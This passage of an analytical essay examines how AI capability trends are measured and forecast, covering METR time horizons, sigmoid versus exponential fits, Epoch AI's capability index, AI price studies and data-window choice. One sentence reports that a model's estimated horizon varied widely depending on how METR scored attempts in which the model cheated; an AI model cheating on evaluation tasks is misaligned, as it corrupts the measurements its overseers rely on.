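Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Kwa and colleagues argue that an AI able to do every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which is a reason to consider such a curve. The data did not move Moss's estimate of the date away from the prior.

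### What the older models added

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four curves looked unlikely to fit that data. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best.

Moss then merged the old and new data and refitted all four curves. Their scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points, and the Brier score was 0.064. Adding the older models did not show which shape fits best, because they introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss did not fit two joined lines because the programs take a long time to run. Moss thinks the newer data alone is probably the better basis for a forecast.

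Kwa also disputed Moss's claim that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. Moss had argued that unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Kwa replied that METR's curves already largely reflect this, because METR fits them to all the tasks of a given length. Moss agreed that he had misdescribed METR's method, but he did not accept that it measures the same quantity as his.

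The shape of the curve affects how much this dispute matters for forecasts. In Moss's analysis, allowing for the hard tasks delays the forecast date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the linear curve and by 11 months on the quadratic. The delay is shorter on the quadratic curve because it is rising faster by then.

### When does a ceiling become visible?

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. If E(t) is the exponential that it follows at first and C is the ceiling, the sigmoid can be written as

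h(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/C)

While E is much smaller than C, the denominator is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. For example, two sigmoids with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours could follow the same exponential, which doubles every six months and is at 10 hours today.

| Date | Horizon with a 100-hour ceiling | Horizon with a 1,000-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 0.62 hours | 0.62 hours |
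| One year ago | 2.4 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Today | 9.1 hours | 9.9 hours |
| In two years | 62 hours | 138 hours |
| In four years | 96 hours | 719 hours |

The difference today is only about 9%. Suppose the true ceiling is the lower one, 100 hours. Even if the analyst knew the exponential exactly, measuring today's horizon 10% too high would give a best fit with no ceiling, and measuring it 10% too low would give an estimated ceiling of 45 hours.

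A sigmoid reaches its inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, at half its ceiling. An exponential that matched its early growth would by then be twice as high, a gap about as large as METR's typical error for a single model. Measurements of several models could reveal the slowdown earlier, but only if their errors are not all in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues write of the trend in their own data that, without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau."

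### A forecast that growth was about to flatten

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so in this fit, growth in minutes per year had already peaked. They say METR's paper had put a sigmoid's inflection point far in the future.

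METR's line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues' sigmoid minimises squared errors in minutes. In minutes, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon is larger than a hundredfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon. The models of 2024 and 2025 therefore almost entirely determine the sigmoid's fit, much as if the data started in 2024 instead of 2019.

The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. This is weak evidence about the shape of growth, because METR did not choose its curve to minimise that error. A more flexible exponential model in the same paper had an error of 2,875, even though it includes METR's curve as a special case. This is possible only because the researchers fitted the flexible model to task successes instead of horizons.

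Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a plateau. They split ability into the skill of the base model and the contribution of reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Both b and r are sigmoids, and r applies only to reasoning models. The fit puts the inflection point of b, the base part, at 21 November 2024 and that of r, the reasoning part, at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over as the main source of improvement just as base models stopped improving quickly, so the combined trend looked like unbroken exponential growth. Continued exponential growth would then need another breakthrough of similar size.

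The estimated inflection date for the reasoning part is less well supported than the other date. At most seven of the 15 models use reasoning, and the last of those came out more than six months before the estimated inflection. Ge and colleagues were therefore estimating the ceiling from the early part of the curve, where the ceiling has little effect on the curve's shape.

They also prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. Between the inflections, the growth rate on a log scale falls as each component levels off, whereas METR's measured growth rate rose in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that rise only because reasoning switches on partway through.

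Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their models have more parameters than METR's and that they checked the models' fit only on the data used to estimate them. They haven't validated the assumption that the two parts multiply. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have refuted exponential growth.

### What the later horizons rule out

The single sigmoid predicts that the horizon will level off at roughly three to four hours, which can be checked against later models. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, and o3, released seven weeks before that point, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

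Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes, above this ceiling. This is weak evidence on its own, since METR's interval extended down to 170 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, was also above the ceiling. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

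The single sigmoid's ceiling was almost certainly too low, even though these later horizons come from METR's revised tasks and o3's 110 minutes come from the original ones. If the revision made recent horizons 1.5 times as long, the ceiling would rise to 4.5 to 6 hours. Opus 4.6's interval would no longer exclude that ceiling, but the central estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would still be at least twice as high.

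The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. We therefore can't use models from the spring to tell which is right. Both forecasts were probably too low. Starting from o3 and doubling every 207 days gives a time horizon of about 6 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The two-part model also has an approximate upper limit. The reasoning part has reached half its maximum at its inflection point, so it can at most double the horizon after that. If the base part has levelled off by then, the same calculation gives a limit of about 15 hours. Mythos Preview was already slightly above that, although the change of tasks could explain the difference.

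Evidence on growth after July 2026 is mixed:

- METR's November update added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.
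- METR also examined Anthropic's internal data up to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own earlier figure was 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to newer, unreleased models. METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report.
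- Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to OpenAI's data on its own research work. The task length at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is a useful check on how far benchmark trends carry over to real work, but four months are too short to show whether growth is flattening.

The first two reports count against a general plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks with easily checked answers, but they can't rule out a later one. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have passed every test so far, and anyone who expects a plateau can raise the ceiling whenever a new model exceeds it. A forecast of flattening is testable only if it specifies a ceiling or a date, as Ge and colleagues' did.

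*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists their forecast with others that predicted a plateau too early. For example, official projections for solar power repeatedly showed growth leveling off, but it didn't. The essay includes these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are wrong. It also describes a real plateau in aircraft speed records, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

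Measurement limits make flattening hard to detect. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper on AI coding agents, follows METR's rule and excludes models with estimated horizons above 16 hours from its trend fits. Near that limit, the rule tends to drop models whose horizons METR overestimates and keep those whose horizons it underestimates. The last points would therefore tend to fall below the trend line even if growth were steady, as they would if growth had begun to flatten.

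## Can a change in measurement look like a change in trend?

A fitted growth rate can change when the tests behind the scores change, even if the data window stays the same. When METR replaced its original task suite with TH1.1, the fitted doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 days.

| Window starts in | Old suite | New suite | Increase in doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
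| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | none |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 26% |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 23% |

The last column is calculated from METR's doubling times. On either suite, starting the window in 2024 instead of 2023 makes the estimated growth about 50% faster. Changing the tasks has roughly half that effect. With a 2023 start, the new tasks bring forward the forecast date of a work-month horizon, extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, by about six months. The choice of start date moves the forecast by up to a year and a half.

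The new tasks lowered the early estimates and raised the later ones. METR reports that the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The GPT-4 versions strongly affect the slope since 2023 because they are the first two points in that window. By a rough calculation, they account for more than half of the increase in that slope. They have little effect on the slope since 2019 because they are close to that window's average release date, and the three oldest models in it keep their old estimates. The matching figures of 196 days are therefore weak evidence that the two suites agree.

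METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which gives a slightly different underlying trend. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, which mattered much less. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes.

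### Horizons near the top of the task suite

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and none that take over 30 hours. METR measured human working times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The researchers are likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which makes the best models' horizons too long. Correcting for this could lower the horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

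Because the best models fail few tasks, the shape of the fitted curve also strongly affects their horizons. The mistake METR corrected in March was a penalty on steep curves. It made every curve too shallow, which lengthened strong models' horizons by up to 20% and tended to shorten those of weak models. Both effects made the trend look steeper than it was.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon when METR wrote the note, so it was the model most sensitive to these choices:

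| Method | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12.0 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The second row is strange because giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there make the whole curve shallower and move the 50% point towards longer tasks. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

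All these values fall within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the modelling choices.

How METR scored cheating mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

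Errors that affect only long tasks can distort the trend over a short window much more than over a long one. In its January note on the measure's limits, METR argues that the long-run doubling time is fairly robust to such errors because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the researchers misjudged the long tasks in a consistent direction, they could also be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

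Suppose the overestimate grows steadily with task length and reaches a factor of two for the longest tasks. Then one of the about 13 doublings measured over the whole range is false, and the measured growth rate is about 8% too high. If the whole error instead builds up between one-hour and five-hour tasks, one of the 2.4 doublings measured between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 is false, and the measured growth rate between those two models is about 70% too high.

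The newest models aren't the hardest to measure on every scale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices, estimated the capability of 782 models from 64 benchmarks. The typical standard error fell from 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 for the most capable fifth. Companies and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks, and the extra scores more than offset the precision lost on benchmarks that had become too easy.

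### Why acceleration depends on the scale

Even perfectly precise scores would leave a problem. Suppose capability on one scale rises in a straight line, y = a + b·t. A second scale, z = f(y), ranks all models in the same order as long as f always rises. Growth on the second scale is

dz/dt = f′(y) · b

If a trend is steady on one scale and a function f converts that scale to another, the trend on the second scale speeds up wherever f gets steeper, although nothing about the models has changed. For example, steady growth in the logarithm of the time horizon becomes accelerating growth when the horizon is measured in minutes.

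Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of progress. If minutes of time horizon did, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (293 to 719 minutes in Lewis's figures) would be larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5. On METR's suite, solving another 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so the share of tasks solved rises roughly in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. In that case, the exponential growth in the horizon could come from how people work rather than how AI improves.

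Changing the scale can also remove a break. If every ECI point above the frontier's April 2024 level counted as 0.54 points, no model would change rank, but growth after Epoch AI's break would fall from 15.5 points a year to 8.3, the same as before the break.

Such a scale looks contrived, and the ECI's formula does fix the spacing of models. It assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis replies that the data are a weak test of this assumption. In the comparison by Ho and colleagues, a straight line cut off at both ends (R² of 0.868) fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did (0.864). If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the scores determine only the order of the models. Lewis accepts that replacing one common curve with another would mostly affect small gaps between models and leave the broad picture unchanged.

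### Could one artefact explain both accelerations?

The ECI and the time horizon both sped up around 2024, which looks like two measures confirming each other. Lewis argues that both may have the same flaw:

1. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes on the ECI are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks.
2. Reasoning models, which are especially good at such tasks, arrived at about the same time. The new benchmarks may have tilted the index towards their strengths.
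3. METR's suite also joins two kinds of test. The easiest quarter consists mainly of single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks. Progress sped up roughly when models passed from one kind to the other.

A long task resembles a chain of short steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 50 steps, raising p from 98% to 99% raises the success rate from 36% to 61%. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like faster progress once models reach longer tasks. Lewis also notes that WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope.

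Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks don't distort it if the curves have the same shape and measure the same ability. Older benchmarks may also seem less steep because most of the tested models are recent and score close to 100% on them. Lewis did not re-estimate the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, expecting results too noisy to settle the question.

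Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which gives some independent support for an artefact in the time horizon. But the artefact can't explain the whole acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes was already above that range, and the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between that model and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later.

The best reply comes from comparing companies on the same index. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer points out that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such acceleration in 2024, but their growth roughly doubled in late 2025. If the ECI scale were stretched above a certain level, Anthropic's trend should have steepened when its models reached that level. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 points, already above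 the frontier's April 2024 level.

nostalgebraist draws a different conclusion from the comparison, namely that large-scale training for reasoning may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. A narrower version of Lewis's objection survives. If the new benchmarks favour reasoning models in particular, OpenAI's trend would bend first because OpenAI released such models first. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, well before the company's apparent break. That counts against the narrower version too, although the Anthropic data are too sparse to date the break precisely.

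### The November 2026 revision of the ECI

Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI while forecasters were using it. Its *Publications* page dates the new method to 4 November 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for all the scores together, so analysts can calculate how likely one model is to be ahead of another, allowing for errors the two share.

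A week later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The model, its benchmark results and the method were all new, so the score doesn't show that the revision steepened the trend. Isolating the revision's effect would require applying both methods to the same results. The doubling of growth in 2024 seems to have survived the revision, since nostalgebraist still described it later that month.

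*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a weakness in how the new method handles perfect scores. A logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless the analyst clips it (lowers it) to a value such as 99% or 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99% corresponds to a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to 33 points above. A model's results on other benchmarks would narrow this gap in its overall score, but the choice of clipping value matters most for the strongest models, because they get the most perfect scores.

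Clipping doesn't always affect a trend much. Zhu's capability scale, which also uses a logistic formula, changes scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9%. Halving this adjustment changed the estimated yearly fall in the log of AI prices only from 0.50 to 0.49.

### The same ranking can give a different rate

Lewis thinks economic indicators may be the least bad summary of AI progress, because money has a concrete meaning. But a fall in the price of AI means little unless the analyst adjusts for model quality, which requires a capability scale. Zhu's study shows how much the spacing of that scale can matter.

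Zhu estimated how quickly the price of a token fell between January 2025 and July 2026 for a model of fixed capability, using the equation

log(price) = α + β · capability + δ(month)

Here β is the price gradient, which measures how much prices rise with capability, and δ(month) is the price level in each month. The yearly change in δ equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. The average log price on the market rose slightly, by 0.07 a year, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models being released at similar prices.

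Ten benchmarks link the older and newer models on Zhu's scale. Zhu checked whether any of them gave different results for models from different years even when their capability was the same, which could mean that some models had trained on the questions. Six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked failed. Zhu then re-estimated the scale without those six. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price decline slowed:

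| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly decline, all ten | Yearly decline, without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the errors | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 |
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 |

The declines are in logs, with the equivalent percentages in brackets. The first two differences are statistically significant. The third comes from the treatment Zhu had specified in advance, and its interval, from −0.32 to 0.67, includes zero, so it doesn't establish an effect. That treatment also biases the price gradient towards zero, which may hide part of the difference. Zhu does not know which treatment is right.

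When Zhu ignored the errors, removing the six benchmarks cut the typical price gradient from 1.00 to 0.48 and reversed its trend. The gradient fell from 1.24 to 0.63 over successive periods with all ten benchmarks, but rose from 0.27 to 0.49 without the six. Moving models closer together or further apart on the scale can change the gradient in these ways even if the models' order stays the same.

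Zhu's result shows that a rate can change with the choice of benchmarks even when the ranking of models stays stable, especially if the rate depends on the distances between particular models. It doesn't show that the growth of capability itself is equally sensitive to that choice, because the average capability of the models on sale rose by almost the same amount with either set of benchmarks (1.48 and 1.55 standard deviations).

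One month of data from a different source also changed the main result. The first version of Zhu's paper included August 2026 and reported a yearly decline of 0.73. Prices for August came from live web pages, while earlier prices came from archived copies. Almost all the listings changed with the source, but models with a price in both July and August had a median price change of zero. Ending the window in July reduced the estimated yearly decline to 0.51.

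The result for the price of a completed task was weaker still. This price depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. In the first version of the paper, Zhu reported that it had stopped falling, but the direction of the trend depended on the length of the rolling window, the stretch of months covered by each regression. In the revised version, 7-month windows give a rise of 0.79 a year and 13-month windows a fall of 0.48, and both intervals include zero. The 7-month series starts in September 2025 and the 13-month series in March 2026, because a rolling window gives no result until it is full. In the November version, Zhu withdraws the earlier result and finds no established decline.

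### What a long window has to join together

Extending a record back in time usually means joining scores that researchers obtained in different ways, as METR did for its window since 2019. Seven of Zhu's ten linking benchmarks are older than nearly every model in the price data, and developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on those ten benchmarks.

A join can introduce a one-off shift in the scores. If all scores after the join are too high by c, the fitted slope is too steep by

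6k(1 − k) · c / L

where L is the length of the window in years, k is how far through the window the join falls, and the models are evenly spaced. A shift of one doubling in the middle of METR's window since 2019 would add about 0.22 doublings a year, or 12% of the measured rate. In the window since 2024, it would add one doubling a year, or 24%. A longer window therefore dilutes this kind of error.

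A longer record doesn't help if the scale stretches where the later tests are joined to the earlier ones. If the later tests exaggerate every gain by 30%, growth after the join looks 30% faster than it is. More data would only make this false break look more statistically significant.

Testing the same models with both the old and new methods can reveal a stretch, as METR's comparison of models released since 2023 did. METR has no such comparison for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Extending the window back to 2019 adds four years of data, but it requires assuming that a doubling in 2020 represents the same amount of progress as one in 2025.

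## Which data window gives the best forecasts?

Forecasters have to estimate the growth rate over the next few years from models that already exist. A long window averages over many models but may mix in an old growth rate, while a short window leaves out the old rate but has few models from which to estimate the new one. The best window minimizes the total error from outdated data and small samples.

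### Noise against bias

If models scatter independently around a straight line, the variance of the fitted slope is roughly

variance of slope ≈ 12·s² / (n·L²)

where n is the number of evenly spaced models, L is the span of the window in years, and s is the standard deviation of the scatter. When companies release models at a steady pace, n grows in proportion to L, so halving the window makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large.

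A window that starts before a break also has a bias. The old growth rate gets a weight of k²(3 − 2k), where k is the share of the window before the break, and the bias is this weight times the change in the growth rate. The typical error combines the two:

typical error = √(variance + bias²)

Suppose growth rises from 8 points a year to 15, close to Epoch AI's estimates for the ECI before and after April 2024. Suppose also that companies release five frontier models a year, and that their scores scatter around the trend by 1.5 points. The table gives the typical error of the estimated slope, in points a year.

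| Time since the break | Only data after the break | With 3 earlier months | With 6 earlier months | With 1 earlier year | Average of the four slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 18 months | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Six months after the break, forecasts from the new data alone have an error of 6.6, almost as large as the change in growth. Adding one full earlier year reduces the error to 5.3, even though the old rate then gets three quarters of the weight. With three earlier years, the error is 6.6 again, nearly all of it bias. By twelve months after the break, the new data alone give an error of 2.3, and adding one earlier year raises it to 3.6.

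The formula is rough for so few points. At five models a year, the first six months include two or three models, and the exact standard error is 10.6 with two and 5.3 with three.

Including a few months of data from before the growth rate changed helps in every row of the table, because growth near the edge of a window has little effect on the slope of the fitted line. For example, adding three earlier months to a six-month window makes it 50% longer, but the old growth rate gets only 26% of the weight in the fitted slope.

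This advantage disappears if scores also jumped at the break. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and other models were 4.7 points apart in September 2024. With a jump of that size, adding three earlier months would raise the error from 6.6 to about 7.5 after six months and from 2.3 to about 3.3 after twelve. An analyst who suspects a jump should leave out the older models or fit a separate level for them.

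### How much old data to keep

The econometrics paper *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proves that using only data from after a break does not always give the best forecast. Older data are more useful when the break is small or recent, or when the data became noisier at the break. The last condition may apply to METR's time horizons, since METR's estimates are least precise for the newest models. The proof assumes no further break before the date of the forecast.

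They also derive a formula for the best share of old data. For a random walk with drift, where the growth rate is the average step, it reduces to

best share of old data = s² / (2·p·D²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, p is the number of years since the break, and D is the change in the growth rate. If s is 3 points, growth rises from 8 to 15 points a year, and there are six months of new data, the share is 18%, or about six weeks of old data. If growth had risen only from 8 to 10, the best choice under the formula would be to keep the whole record for more than a year after the break.

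In practice the analyst knows neither the date of the break nor its size. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of coping with this:

- **Post-break data only:** estimate the date of the break and discard everything before it.
- **Trade-off:** estimate the date and size of the break, then calculate the best share of old data from them.
- **Cross-validation:** try many start dates and keep the one that would have given the best forecasts over the last quarter of the record.
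- **Pooling:** make a forecast from every possible start date and average them all.

They tested these methods on 5,000 simulated series for each kind of break. The table shows results for series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Each figure is a method's mean squared forecast error divided by the error from using the full record, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate.

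| What changed at the break | Post-break data only | Trade-off | Cross-validation | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Small change in the relationship | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Large change in the relationship | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only the noise, which quadrupled | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Pooling works best for the small break, which is hard to date. After a large break, discarding the old data works better because many of the pooled forecasts still use them. But discarding old data raises the squared error by 21% when only the noise has changed. Pooling is safer for someone who doesn't know which situation they are in, since it never does much worse than the full record and often does much better.

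The trade-off method usually did slightly worse than simply discarding the old data, even though it is designed to find the best mix of old and new data, because it depends on poor estimates of the break. Even for the large break in the table, the estimated date was on average the 62nd observation instead of the 75th.

Cross-validation could never discard all the data from before the break, because it reserved 25 observations for scoring and needed at least ten more to fit the equation. Reserving data for scoring would be a bigger problem for AI trends. The last quarter of a 14-model record contains only three or four models, so one unusual score could decide which window is chosen.

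The ECI example in the earlier table also shows the benefit of pooling. Six months after the break, the average of the four windows has a smaller error than any single window, because averaging reduces both the noise from the shortest window and the bias from the longest. However, all four windows start close to the break, and adding many longer ones would bring back the bias.

Choosing a window is harder when the trend has broken more than once. If the growth rate rose at each break, the oldest data are the most misleading, but if it rose and then returned to its earlier level, the oldest data may be more useful than data from the faster period.

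Trying many windows creates the same problem as searching for a break date, because one window may look good by chance. In 2012 Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue proposed tests for comparing forecasting methods that don't rely on a single window. The analyst calculates the test statistic for a range of window lengths, then compares the largest value or the average with a threshold that accounts for trying many windows. This prevents an analyst from choosing the window that gives the desired answer, but it doesn't identify the best window.

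### Starting from the line or from the latest score

The choice of window also depends on where the forecast starts. A forecast from a fitted line returns to that line, whereas a random walk with drift starts from the latest score and adds the average step. Clements and Hendry calculated how much accuracy a forecaster loses by choosing the wrong one. For a record of 14 evenly spaced observations, their formulas give:

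| True process | Method used | Squared error relative to the right method, 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Fitted line | 2.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Trend-stationary | Random walk with drift | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |

Starting from the latest score is therefore the safer choice for forecasting the next model. Further ahead, the two mistakes increase forecast error by about the same amount. These figures assume a constant growth rate. Clements and Hendry note that random walk forecasts are more accurate after breaks because each new forecast starts from the current level.

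They also compared the methods on UK national income from 1870 to 1993. A simple trend line gave the least accurate forecasts up to 50 years ahead. Beyond that, trend lines did better than random walks, although few forecasts reached that far.

If departures from the trend last, the formula for the variance of a fitted slope also gives a value that is far too small. In one simulation of random walks with 100 observations, the reported standard error of the slope was about 12 times too small. With 14 observations, it would be about four times too small. An analyst who relied on the formula would be too confident in a short window.

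### What other technologies show

Other technologies provide far more forecasts to check than AI does. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, computer memory and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

Their method is a random walk with drift for the logarithm of cost. For each technology and each past year, they pretended not to know the future and did the following:

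1. They took the average of the last m yearly changes as the growth rate.
2. They extended that rate from the latest cost, up to 20 years ahead.
3. They compared the forecasts with what happened.

With m = 5, this gave 6,391 forecasts. If yearly shocks have a variance of K² and the growth rate never changes, the variance of the forecast error h years ahead is

K² · (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The h²/m term comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon h equals the window length m. A longer window reduces only the h²/m term.

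The real errors grew with h much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that 63% of each year's shock is added again the following year. Under that assumption, a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, rather than by a return to trend.

But the evidence for this carry-over is indirect. Farmer and Lafond chose 63% because it matched the size of the errors, while direct estimates from the cost data averaged only 25%. Changes in the underlying growth rates would also make the errors larger. And many of the costs are yearly averages, which can make successive changes look related even when the underlying shocks are not.

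**The longest window gave the best forecasts.** Farmer and Lafond tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 years. The errors fell with each increase, by about as much as they would if growth rates were constant. Some technologies had breaks, but these were neither large nor common enough to make old data harmful on average.

This result may not carry over to AI. The tests left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over their full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. Leaving them out probably made past trends look more reliable than they were. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test windows beyond 16 years, and METR's series covers only about seven years.

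AI is also improving unusually fast. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, while METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so forecasts for AI could be less accurate than those for most of the 53 technologies. The comparison is loose because their data cover costs rather than ability.

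The formula can still give the probability of a break above which a short window is the better choice. Suppose yearly shocks in the ECI have a standard deviation of 3 points and the forecast is for two years ahead. With a constant growth rate, the typical error is 4.8 points for a 6.8-year window and 6.5 points for a 1.5-year window, the lengths of METR's windows starting in 2019 and 2024. If growth instead rose from 8 to 15 points a year at the start of the shorter window, the long window's error would be 11.9 points, while the short window's would stay at 6.5.

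The short window therefore has the smaller expected squared error if the probability of such a break is above about 16%, whatever the forecast horizon. For a rise from 8 to only 10 points a year, the long window would be better even if the break were certain. The choice thus depends on the likely size of a break as well as on whether one occurred.

Replacing time with another explanatory variable may not avoid these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which cost falls as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, both sets of forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

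### Epoch AI's backtest

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, which found that progress on three of four measures had sped up, is the most thorough backtest on AI capabilities so far. It used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and forecast the later scores, then added the next observation and repeated the process. The first cut-off was January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI chose these dates so that each curve had at least four or five data points.

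It compared eight curves:

- **Straight lines:** one line throughout, separate lines for reasoning and other models, or a line that may bend once if the BIC favours it.
- **Smoothly accelerating curves:** a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date.

Epoch AI measured the typical size of forecast errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon in advance so that it couldn't later pick whichever horizon gave the clearest result. It calculated errors both per release and per day so that periods with many releases did not dominate.

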